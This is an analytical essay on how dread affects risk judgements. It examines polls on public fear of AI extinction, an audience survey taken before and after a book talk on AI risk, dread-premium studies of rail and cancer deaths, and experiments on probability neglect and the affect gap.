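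Those data are more than two years old, and the news has since become more alarming. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Either could be catastrophic, so the question does not compare large harms with small ones, but it does bear on control. An autonomous agent is the less controllable of the two and, on the dread account, should be the more frightening. Distrust may matter more here than dread, since 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

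None of these surveys shows whether fear comes before judgement or after it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire tested on three areas of AI use, treats perceived threat as a precondition for fear and reports that perceived threat led to fear. In the affect heuristic, fear comes before the judgement, and the survey data fit either order.

### Familiarity with AI

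People who know more about AI tend to like it more, and *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) collects earlier evidence for this. In a series of German studies, Said and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI saw fewer risks in it and more benefits. Horowitz and colleagues found that familiarity was associated with support for autonomous cars and surgery, but not for autonomous weapons.

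People can also like AI without thinking it safe. Gabbiadini and colleagues asked 291 people, with an average age of 27, how much they knew about AI. Those who said they knew more tended to think it more valuable to society, with a correlation of 0.23, but knowledge was only weakly related to perceived risk, and that relation was not statistically significant.

Even a strong correlation between unfamiliarity and concern would be ambiguous, because people choose how much they use AI. Somebody who finds chatbots sinister has good reason to avoid them, so concern could cause unfamiliarity. To find out whether unfamiliarity causes concern, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to use AI or not use it for some months, then compare their concern.

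Americans' concern about AI has grown even as the technology has become more familiar. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, reports that in Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by the middle of 2026. Among people under 30 it reached 55 per cent. Chatbots went from a curiosity to an everyday tool over the same period, so concern should have fallen if familiarity were the main influence. But the news about AI changed in those years, and regular use may teach people about real faults. The Pew question is also not about catastrophe.

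Rafe and colleagues offer a different reason for doubting that novelty explains much. They sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups based on their answers to nine of Pew's questions about AI, and labelled the most worried group, 29 per cent of the sample, "Extreme Alarm". The groups more worried about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on their local roads as more serious problems. Novelty is unlikely to explain that difference, because speeding and drunk driving are familiar hazards. Perhaps some people worry more about everything, or simply give stronger answers in surveys. Either way, part of the apparent fear of AI in a poll would also have appeared in answers about other subjects.

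### The same questions put to AI experts

Brauner and colleagues gave the same scenarios to the public and to people who study AI, which allows a direct comparison. Averaged over all 71 scenarios, the experts scored likelihood at 25 and the public at 13. The experts also saw more benefit and less risk. But they rated the destruction of humanity as far less likely than the public did (−76 against −20), and the two groups fell on opposite sides of the midpoint on whether AI would escape human control.

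There are several problems with treating the experts' ratings as a benchmark for how far fear has inflated public belief. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and from published email addresses, and 77 of the 119 lived in Germany. More than half described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed rather than expert. Since each person saw only 15 scenarios, the score of −76 comes from about 25 people.

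The scale is also too coarse for the question. The average expert rating for extinction fell between the lowest point, which converts to −100, and the next, which converts to −60. SmarterArticles reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. An expert who thought the chance was 10 per cent might well choose the second-lowest point, because 10 per cent is unlikely. An expert who thought it was 1 in 10,000 might choose the same point or the one below. These two beliefs have very different implications for what society should do about AI, but they are at most one step apart on this scale.

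The experts' answers also show some sign of the affect heuristic. Experts who rated AI as riskier tended to rate it as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation was much stronger among the public, at −0.64, so feeling may well have influenced the public's answers more than the experts'.

### The Harvard talk

Asking people for a probability avoids the problem of the coarse verbal scale. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, collected such probabilities from the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the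 end.

Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and 89 of about 180 people answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, or from 50 to 70 per cent using the midpoints.

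The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Because the ranges were 20 points wide, it could only move by a whole range or more, and it could do so if a few people near the middle changed their answers. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

These people also differed greatly from the general public before Soares spoke. About 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls using the same statement, 70 per cent of American voters agreed in 2023, and only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar probability question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5 per cent. The audience's figure of 70 per cent came from people who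 chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, so it is almost no evidence of what people at Harvard or elsewhere believe.

The before-and-after comparison is more reliable, because self-selection cannot produce a change within the same people, although it limits whom the result applies to. But there was no control group, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. Another 64 people answered only one of the two surveys, and the speaker is an author of the paper.

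Before the event, people who had read a lot about the subject gave much the same probabilities as people who had read little. Afterwards, the 15 people who had heard "a little" about it raised their probabilities by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have moved more than the experts because the talk frightened them and they knew too little to question it, or because they had more to learn from a good argument. Kestin and Soares did not measure fear, so their data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

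### Calling extinction likely and carrying on

According to a SmarterArticles essay, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The essay contrasts the survey with a march in London in February 2026, which drew about 300 people and which its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

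In a newer poll with a fuller set of answers, the firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after several AI researchers and executives had issued public warnings. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Americans were not unusual, as IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same poll in six countries, puts the total for those three answers at between 55 and 65 per cent in each.

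Part of the gap between such answers and people's behaviour comes from the wording. Someone who picks "moderate risk" could mean 1 in 3 or 1 in 100, and may think extinction quite improbable. Asking for a number is also imperfect, because the format of the question affects the answer. According to SmarterArticles, the Politico question also asked whether AI would "someday" destroy humanity, which could mean several centuries from now.

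A sincere and urgent belief would not necessarily change anyone's habits either. What an action is worth depends on how much it lowers the risk:

value of an action = fall in probability × badness of the outcome

A woman who believes that AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would not noticeably reduce that chance by no longer using a chatbot to write her emails. She would only lose a convenience. Her belief should show up instead in what she wants governments and companies to do, and in the polls it does to some extent. In the Politico survey, 48 per cent of Americans wanted a pause in AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

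It is also possible that many respondents give their belief very little weight. Answering a pollster has no consequences for the respondent, and someone who had never considered the matter can honestly say "somewhat likely" and not think of it again. That would be a failure to act on a stated probability, the reverse of an exaggerated fear. SmarterArticles favours something like this reading and points out that AI was missing from Gallup's list of Americans' worries in March 2026. But respondents could not have named AI, because Gallup asked about 16 set categories that did not include it.

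Vague wording explains the answers of the 17 per cent who said "almost certainly" least well, though even they may expect the catastrophe to come long after they die. Researchers would learn more by asking them whether they expect it before they retire and whether they are still paying into a pension.

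## Valuation studies: whether people knowingly give more weight to dreaded deaths

Ratings of riskiness mix likelihood with badness, so economists state the probability of death and ask people what they would give up to change it. Suppose someone would pay more to avoid a 1-in-a-million chance of dying in a train crash than to avoid the same chance of being run over and killed. If they believe both probabilities, the obvious explanation is that they consider the train crash a worse way to die.

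### Putting a value on a small risk

The simplest method is to ask for the most a person would pay to reduce a risk slightly, known as their willingness to pay. Economists turn the answers into the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. For example, LaPenta, Masatsugu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated Values of Avoiding Cancer Risks by Cancer Site and Population*, start from a payment of $13.71 for cutting one person's risk of premature death by 1 in 1,000,000. If a million people each pay that, one fewer of them dies on average, and together they have paid $13.71 million:

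value of a statistical life = payment / reduction in risk = $13.71 / 0.000001 = $13.71 million

Someone who would pay $13.71 to reduce the risk of one kind of death, and $27.42 for the same reduction in the risk of another, puts a 100 per cent premium on avoiding the second.

People find it hard to put a price on tiny risks, and they often offer similar sums for reductions of very different sizes. Some researchers therefore leave money out and have people trade one risk against another. They ask which of two risks a participant would rather see increased, then make that increase larger until the two options seem equally bad. If a participant thinks an extra 20-in-a-million chance of dying on the road is as bad as an extra 10-in-a-million chance of dying from cancer, they value preventing a cancer death twice as highly as preventing a road death.

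### Trains, fires and murder

In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) used this method to measure dread separately from the size of the risk. They recruited 157 people in three British cities and questioned them in small groups about nine causes of sudden or nearly sudden death. Participants saw the average yearly risk of each cause, in deaths per 50 million people, and adjusted it to their own circumstances. For example, a woman who rarely took trains might lower the estimate of her risk of dying in a rail accident from 40 in 50 million to 5 in 50 million.

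Participants then made the trade-offs twice. In the first round they saw only the numbers, with labels such as "Accident A" in place of the causes. In the second round they knew the causes. Let a and b be the increases in two risks that a participant finds equally bad. Then the dread of B relative to A is:

dread effect = (a / b with causes named) / (a / b with causes hidden)

Suppose a participant treats 10 extra chances of A as equal to 10 of B when the causes are hidden. If the same participant treats 20 of A as equal to 10 of B after learning what A and B are, the dread effect is 2.

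| Cause of death | Average yearly risk, per 50 million | Dread relative to a pedestrian accident |
|---|---|---|
| Rail accident | 40 | 8.65 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.80 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.88 |
| Car accident (two groups) | 1,400 | 1.67 and 1.40 |
| Hazardous factory accident | 250 | 1.53 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.45 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.00 |
| Accident in the home | 2,000 | 0.81 |

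Participants dreaded murder most. The order of the causes is more trustworthy than the ratios because it matched the results of a separate exercise in which participants ranked the deaths by how much they feared them. The ratios depend heavily on the type of average used. For rail, the median was 3.1, the geometric mean was about 8.6, and a few enormous answers raised the ordinary mean to 14,532.

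Most participants also answered the questions in a way that is hard to defend. Given two unnamed risks of 400 and 10 in 50 million, someone who only wants to survive should find 10 extra chances about equally bad on either. By exact calculation, 10 on the larger risk is equivalent to 10.0001 on the smaller. But 112 of the 145 people with usable answers leaned towards making the two total risks equal. Taken to the extreme, this rule makes 10 extra chances on the larger risk equivalent to 400 on the smaller, since both risks then stand at 410. Chilton and colleagues point out that the habit cancels out of the dread effect if a person follows it in both rounds, and 12 of the 13 people they interviewed afterwards said they had been consistent. Even so, it would be rash to base an eightfold policy premium for rail deaths on these answers.

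The same habit may explain why dread need not raise what people pay. In an earlier study, Chilton and several of the same colleagues had found that people valued preventing a rail death slightly less than preventing a road death. They later suggested that people dread rail accidents more but care less about adding to a risk that is already tiny. To illustrate this, they fitted a simple equation to the few available British valuations. With figures from before the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, it gives about £1.33 million for preventing a rail death and £1.36 million for a car death. Dread makes up 98 per cent of the rail figure and 18 per cent of the car figure. With figures from after the crash, the rail value rises to £1.46 million. These estimates rest on a handful of data points from different studies, but they are consistent with people valuing the prevention of a death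 more when they dread it and less when the risk is already small.

### The cancer premium

Governments have considered valuing cancer deaths separately more often than any other kind of dreaded death. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the value of preventing a cancer death at twice that of preventing a road death, and the European Commission recommended a premium of 50 per cent. American agencies normally use the same value for all deaths.

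The evidence is divided. In *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014) surveyed a large national sample of Americans about cancers that would appear ten years after exposure and estimated a premium of 21 per cent over sudden deaths, well below the British figure. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, by McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), reviewed other surveys. In some, people valued a cancer death at 1.8 to 3 times a road death, while several showed no significant difference. A 2012 OECD analysis that pooled many such surveys found no evidence of a premium. Alberini reports in *All cancers are not created equal* that a 2020 study by Jin and colleagues also found no significant difference between illnesses.

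McDonald and colleagues suspected that the surveys disagreed because they described different delays. Cancer usually appears 5 to 25 years after exposure, and people care less about distant harms. If a cancer death is worse than a road death by a factor of 1 + x, comes T years later, and people discount the future at a yearly rate r, then:

value of preventing the cancer death relative to the road death = (1 + x) / (1 + r)^T

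If someone considers a cancer death twice as bad as other deaths but it lies 20 years away, its weight relative to an immediate death from another cause is 2 / 1.81, or 1.11, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. At 5 per cent it is 0.75. The same person could therefore show almost no cancer premium in one survey and a discount in another.

McDonald and colleagues then ran their own trade-off study and found that the illness before death accounted for most of the premium. That illness is an additional harm, and giving weight to it is no more a bias than giving weight to a broken leg. But the systematic review *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?* describes Danish and Irish studies that did not specify how severe the illness would be. People had to imagine the severity, and anyone who imagined it wrongly gave a value based on a factual mistake.

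Illness cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues (2019) surveyed 500 Swedes aged 50 to 74 and found a premium over road deaths of 92 to 113 per cent for two cancers, but also of 73 per cent for sudden cardiac arrest, which involves no long illness. The premium for the cancers over cardiac arrest was only about 11 to 23 per cent. Much of what looks like special dread of cancer in this survey may therefore be a low value placed on preventing road deaths, perhaps because people believe that careful driving protects them.

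### One large accident or many small ones

None of these studies deals with the feature of dread that matters most for catastrophes, the number of people who die together. Some governments assume the public is averse to large accidents. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations have set the tolerable frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. That works out to 0.0001 expected deaths a year for the smaller accident and 0.00001 for the larger, so the rule is ten times stricter for the larger accident even after accounting for the number of deaths.

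Researchers who ask people to choose mostly do not find an aversion to accidents that kill many at once. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes studied the value of safety on the London Underground. People wanted to pay more to prevent Underground deaths than road deaths, but not because many might die at once. They did not generally think a single accident was worse than separate accidents that killed the same number in total. In 2010 Christoph Rheinberger gave lay people and hazard experts choices between risks involving 1 to 100 deaths, and neither group was averse to the larger accidents.

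People may even prefer risking a larger loss to accepting a smaller, certain one. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78 per cent of participants preferred a two-thirds chance that 600 people would die to the certainty that 400 would. But when the researchers described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Because the wording reversed the majority's choice, these answers are weak evidence that people have a settled view about large accidents.

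Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, showed in 1980 that a concern for fairness can also conflict with aversion to catastrophe. Suppose that two people face independent risks of death that add up to 20 per cent. If one person bears all the risk, the chance that both die is zero. If they share it equally, each faces a 10 per cent risk, and the chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chance that neither dies also rises, from 80 to 81 per cent, so the expected number of deaths stays at 0.2. Anyone who prefers the equal division because it is fairer has to accept a greater chance that both people die.

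There may still be good reason to fear the large accident more. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) simulated populations that lost the same number of people either all at once or gradually. The sudden loss reduced the population more over time, and the researchers expected the difference to be greatest when the victims were children or young adults, who would otherwise have had children of their own. They concluded that fearing the sudden loss more is "ecologically rational", meaning that the fear suits people's environment, whether or not they know why.

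In a hypothetical case, if 100 people die at the start of a decade, the population loses 1,000 years of life within that decade. If 10 people die at the start of each year instead, it loses 100 years of life from the first group, 90 from the second and so on, or 550 in all. If there is one birth for every 20 years of life, the sudden loss prevents 50 births and the gradual loss about 27.

In this example, though, the difference comes entirely from placing the disaster at the start. If it were equally likely to strike in any of the ten years, the average loss would also be 550 years. The argument is much stronger when the population cannot recover. A village of 100 people has no next generation if everyone dies in one year, but it may be as large as ever if 100 deaths are spread over a century. This is a reason to treat extinction differently from other disasters, but it gives little support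 for fearing a plane crash more than the same number of deaths on the road.

### The dispute over what dread expresses

Slovic and other scholars credit the public with a "rival rationality" that includes dread. A factory that exposes its neighbours to a risk for the owners' profit wrongs them in a way that a skiing accident does not wrong the skier, even if the chance of death is the same. Sunstein accepts part of this, and argued in his 1997 article *Bad Deaths* that a premium can be appropriate for deaths that are especially frightening or beyond the victim's control. But he thinks people apply these ideas inconsistently. Passengers choose to fly just as drivers choose to drive, so it is hard to see why only driving should count as a voluntary risk. He attributes much of the remaining concern to factual mistakes.

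Vimefall, Persson and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether people value a life less when the victim had some choice. In *Is prevention of suicide worth less?*, they asked 1,038 people about programmes to prevent suicides and traffic deaths. They expected respondents to be willing to pay less to prevent suicide, because it results at least partly from the person's own decision, but the data did not support this. Suicide is an imperfect test of Slovic's view, since many people regard it as the result of illness. Still, the result suggests that respondents don't simply reduce the value of a life whenever choice is involved.

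Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, wrote a different reply to Sunstein in 2006 with Slovic and two other colleagues. They argued that people judge risks in ways that express their cultural outlook. Egalitarians, who distrust industry and inequality, tend to think nuclear power and pollution are dangerous. People who value hierarchy and individual freedom tend to dismiss those dangers and to worry that gun control will leave them defenceless. On this account, an official who overrides public fear as an error may also be overriding a view about how society should be organised. Sunstein answered that culture often works through the same mental shortcuts he had described, since people hear about some dangers and not others from those around them.

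Kahan's team explained well why the disagreements persist, but that doesn't make the beliefs correct. An egalitarian may reasonably think a death from a company's negligence is worse than a death from a fall, and that can justify placing a higher value on preventing it. But this judgment doesn't affect how likely a reactor is to melt down, and if someone's values have shaped their estimate of that probability, evidence can still correct it.

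Matthew Adler, an American legal scholar, avoided part of this argument by proposing in 2004 that governments count fear itself as a harm. Agencies already put a price on a day of coughing or headache, and he suggested doing the same for a day of fear. If removing a waste dump would spare 100,000 people ten days of fear each, and people would pay $5 to avoid each day, the benefit is $5 million even if the dump would never have killed anyone, because the fear is unpleasant whether or not it is justified.

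But a leaflet that honestly reassured people might achieve much of the same benefit for far less money than removing the dump. Analysts could also count the fear twice, because someone who offers extra money to avoid a dreaded death may already be including the relief from worrying about it. Adler's figure would measure how badly people feel, so it could not show that they had judged the danger correctly.

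### Preference and error in the dread premium

The extra weight people give to deaths preceded by suffering is the best evidence of a preference, provided they have an accurate description of the illness. The extra weight that Chilton's participants gave to murder, rail accidents and public fires is probably also partly a preference, since it remained after they had seen the odds. But Chilton and colleagues deliberately let participants imagine the circumstances of each death, and their measure of dread covers everything except probability, including pain, blame and lack of control. A participant who pictured being trapped in a burning carriage may have been expressing a preference, or may have been wrong about how most rail passengers die.

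Stating the probability also leaves open how much weight people give it. A frightening death might make someone treat the same 1 in 1,000,000 as if it mattered more, without their thinking the death itself any worse on reflection. For two deaths A and B with the same stated probability p, the payment formula gives:

payment for A / payment for B = [w_A(p) × v(A)] / [w_B(p) × v(B)]

A study at a single probability cannot show whether a ratio of 2 arises because people give A's probability more weight or because they consider A twice as bad. If A is simply twice as bad, people should still pay twice as much to avoid it when the researcher raises both risks from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the ratio falls towards 1, dread was changing the weight they gave to the smaller probability.

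## Choice experiments with frightening outcomes

To test whether fear changes how people weigh probabilities, an experimenter has to vary the probability of a frightening outcome and of one that frightens nobody. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) made this comparison in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and Sunstein relied heavily on their results. They distinguished *affect-rich* outcomes, which evoke strong good or bad feelings, from *affect-poor* ones, such as modest sums of money. They predicted that people would care a great deal whether an affect-rich outcome was impossible, possible or certain, but much less about differences between intermediate probabilities.

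### Kisses, tuition fees and electric shocks

Two of their studies were about hope rather than fear. In the kiss study, participants imagined choosing between cash and a kiss from their favourite film star. They preferred the cash when they were sure to get whatever they chose, but preferred the kiss when they had only a small chance of getting either. On the standard theory this should not happen, because lowering both chances equally cannot change which prize is better:

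if v(cash) > v(kiss), then p × v(cash) > p × v(kiss) for every probability p above zero

The tuition study compared a voucher for tuition fees with one for a holiday in Europe. The holiday was the more exciting prize, and its appeal relative to the tuition voucher was greater when the chance of winning was small.

In the shock study, as Sunstein describes it, participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of either a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" or a $20 penalty, and stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Different participants were given a chance of 1, 99 or 100 per cent. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) explain in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* that Rottenstreich and Hsee had set the sums of money to match what people in a pilot study would pay to avoid or obtain the affect-rich outcomes. So $20 is a fair estimate of how bad a typical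 participant thought a shock that was sure to happen would be, and dividing each payment by $20 gives a rough decision weight.

| Outcome | Median payment at 1% | Median payment at 99% | Implied weight at 1% | Implied weight at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

At 1 per cent, the expected loss is 20 cents for either outcome. Participants would pay five times that to avoid the penalty and 35 times that to avoid the shock, which is far too much. At 99 per cent, the expected loss is $19.80, so the $10 they would pay to avoid the shock is too little, at only about half the expected loss.

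These are medians from separate groups of people answering questions about imaginary events. Each person saw only one probability, so someone told that the chance was 1 per cent had nothing to compare it with. Probability also had some effect, since the payment for the shock was more than 40 per cent higher at the higher probability. Later writers sometimes omit this. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, a paper on self-driving cars, cites the work as showing that people's assessments were "insensitive" to variations in probability as wide as 0.01 to 0.99.

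A person who pays $7 to avoid an unlikely shock might be paying to avoid the wait. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguished anticipatory emotions, such as dread, which people feel now, from anticipated emotions, which they expect to feel later. Sunstein cites experiments in which people waited through a countdown to a possible shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when the threatened shock was more intense, but not when it was more likely. If the wait is equally unpleasant at any odds, it makes sense to pay to avoid it.

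That explains only half of the result, though. Suppose people would pay $6.80 to avoid the wait and $20 to avoid the shock. At a 1 per cent chance of a shock, they should pay $6.80 + $0.20 = $7, which they did. At 99 per cent, they should pay $6.80 + $19.80 = $26.60, but they offered $10.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran his own experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water, and based the questions on real decisions facing the Environmental Protection Agency. Some versions put the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 and others at 1 in 100,000. Half of the versions mentioned only cancer, while the others described the cancer as "very gruesome and intensely painful" and said that it eats away at the internal organs. Each student answered one version by ticking $0, $25, $50, $100,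 $200, $400 or "$800 or more".

| Cancer risk removed | Plain: mean | Plain: median | Vivid: mean | Vivid: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $25 | $132.95 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $100 | $241.30 | $100 |

Under the standard theory, students should have paid about ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. The mean payment rose by a factor of 2.7 with the plain description and 1.8 with the vivid one. The median payment did not rise at all in the vivid groups, but Sunstein warns against relying on the medians because students had so few amounts to choose from.

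If the vivid description had only made the cancer seem worse, it should have raised both payments by the same proportion. But the vivid groups paid 87 per cent more than the plain groups to remove the smaller risk and only 24 per cent more to remove the larger one, which suggests that the description changed how much weight students gave the smaller probability. However, each group had only about 20 students, and the difference between the plain and vivid groups in their response to probability was not statistically significant. Neither was the overall effect of the vivid description. Sunstein reports both facts but calls the result "highly suggestive", which overstates the evidence. The experiment is good evidence that students responded too little to a tenfold change in risk, but very little evidence that emotion was the reason.

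The means also allow a different reading, in which each payment consists of a fixed sum plus a price for every one-in-a-million of risk:

plain description: payment ≈ $58 + $13.69 × (risk in millionths)

vivid description: payment ≈ $121 + $12.04 × (risk in millionths)

A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is not evidence for this reading. But if the reading is right, the vivid description doubled the fixed sum and hardly changed how much students cared about each extra unit of risk. The fixed sum could be what they would pay to remove the threat altogether. Sunstein had asked about eliminating the risk, and he notes that people will pay far more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount and leave some in place.

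The list of amounts may also have reduced the differences between answers. A student who thought removing the smaller risk was worth $10 had to tick $0 or $25, and one who thought removing the larger risk was worth $2,000 could only tick "$800 or more".

People also respond weakly to small probabilities when nobody has tried to frighten them. Sunstein cites a 1995 study in which people would pay only 20 per cent more to reduce the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. They had seen both figures, so the weak response cannot be due to having nothing to compare. In a study of hazardous waste, people offered to pay less for larger reductions in risk. Weak responses to small probabilities are therefore evidence of a special role for fear only if they are even weaker when the outcome is frightening.

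Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, with reactions to radon gas, which mostly does not. In the high-outrage condition, people responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000. When the two hazards carried the same risk, people saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced the effect of outrage, but only to about that of a 2,000-fold difference.

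Sandman's team measured ratings of threat and intentions to act. People who distrust whoever runs a waste site may also believe the risk is higher than stated, and that belief is not probability neglect.

### A choice between fever and diarrhoea

"Probability neglect" can refer to stronger or weaker claims. A person who neglects probability completely gives a possible harm the same weight however likely it is, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as much as a chance of 999 in 1,000. A person with reduced sensitivity to probability gives likelier harms more weight, but not proportionally more. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed a specific kind of reduced sensitivity, in which the weight jumps as soon as an outcome becomes possible, changes little across middle probabilities and jumps again just before certainty. People show a milder version of this pattern when they gamble for money.

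Pachur and colleagues tested for complete neglect of probability by comparing two decision rules. Someone using the expected-value rule multiplies each harm by its probability and picks the option with the smaller result. Someone using the *minimax* rule compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the milder one, regardless of probability.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, describe a choice for which the two rules give different answers. A patient has to take one of two equally effective drugs. Drug A has a 15 per cent chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10 per cent chance of causing diarrhoea. She has already said she would pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea if either were certain.

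drug A: 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 francs

drug B: 0.10 × 20 = 2.00 francs

Drug B is the better choice under the expected-value rule because its expected loss is smaller, but drug A is better under the minimax rule because its side effect, fever, is milder.

If she picks drug A, though, she has not necessarily ignored the odds. Diarrhoea is a third worse than fever for her, so she will also pick drug A if her decision weight for 15 per cent is less than a third higher than her weight for 10 per cent, which requires only moderately curved weights. A better test would make the fever 99 per cent likely and the diarrhoea 1 per cent likely. Even with the very flat weights implied by the shock study, 0.50 for 99 per cent and 0.35 for 1 per cent, the weighted loss is 7.50 francs for the fever and 7.00 francs for the diarrhoea, so she should switch to drug B. Someone who strictly follows the minimax rule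 would still choose the nearly certain fever.

Pachur and colleagues first had each participant put a price on 12 side effects, including insomnia, depression and memory loss. Participants then made 13 choices between drugs and 13 between monetary losses. The losses matched each person's own prices, so the patient in the example would have chosen between a 15 per cent chance of losing 15 francs and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. Anyone who valued side effects consistently and weighed them like money should have made the same choice both times. The 40 students in the first study reversed their choice 46 per cent of the time. The researchers called this difference the *affect gap*.

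Some reversals are inevitable because people choose inconsistently. But among reversals where the two rules led to different choices, 86 per cent fitted expected value for money and minimax for the drugs. Random inconsistency would have produced minimax for money and expected value for the drugs just as often.

The researchers repeated the study with 96 other students. They also ran a version with 80 students that used pleasant outcomes, hotel extras such as a sauna or a sea view. The corresponding rule there is to pick the option with the best possible outcome. The researchers classified participants by the rule that better fitted their choices, and counted those who fitted neither as guessing or using some other rule.

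| Outcomes other than money | Money: expected value | Money: outcome only | Other outcomes: expected value | Other outcomes: outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (40 students) | 60% | 5% | 30% | 45% |
| Hotel extras (80 students) | 94% | 4% | 59% | 39% |
| Side effects (96 students) | 73% | 21% | 20% | 76% |

In the larger study of side effects, information about the drugs was hidden behind boxes on a screen, and the researchers counted how often participants clicked on each box. When choosing between options involving money, participants looked up outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. When choosing between drugs, they looked up outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. The difference was statistically reliable, but its small size is hard to reconcile with complete neglect of probabilities. Even participants whose choices best fitted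 minimax, a rule that ignores probabilities, looked them up more than four times per choice.

The classification also lacked a category for people with curved decision weights. When Pachur and colleagues fitted a model with such weights to everyone's choices combined, it clearly beat the outcome-only rules for money, but did only about as well as those rules for side effects and hotel extras.

Suter and colleagues designed their experiment to tell the two models apart. They gave 82 students 44 choices between drugs and 44 between monetary losses, enough to fit both models to each individual. In 40 of the 44 drug choices, the milder side effect was also the more likely one, and the researchers set the odds so that curved weights would usually favour the opposite drug from minimax. They included probabilities as low as 0.3 per cent and as high as 98 per cent, where curved weights change fastest,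 while minimax ignores probability. Curved weights best described the large majority of participants when they chose between monetary losses. Minimax fitted a substantially larger share of the same people better when they chose between drugs than when they chose between monetary losses.

So for some people the difference between drugs and money was more than a steeper curve. But even though minimax fit their choices better than its rival, these people might not ignore the odds in every case. Emotion may not be the cause either. On a ten-point scale of how upset they would be, participants rated the side effects 6.3 on average and the matching sums of money 5.7. Such a small difference in feeling seems unlikely to change how people choose by itself, and side effects differ from money in many other ways.

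### Which study Many Labs 2 repeated

In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large collaboration led by Richard Klein that repeated published psychology experiments at many sites, retested one of Rottenstreich and Hsee's findings and failed to replicate it. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists an effect of d = −0.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.03. (d measures a difference in units of standard deviation, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.) The minus sign means that people were slightly less inclined to choose the emotionally attractive prize when it was uncertain than when it was certain.

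The odds ratio was 0.87, which means that if half of the participants would choose the kiss when it was certain, about 47 per cent would choose it when it was unlikely. A difference of three percentage points matters little in practice, but the original result requires a large shift in the opposite direction.

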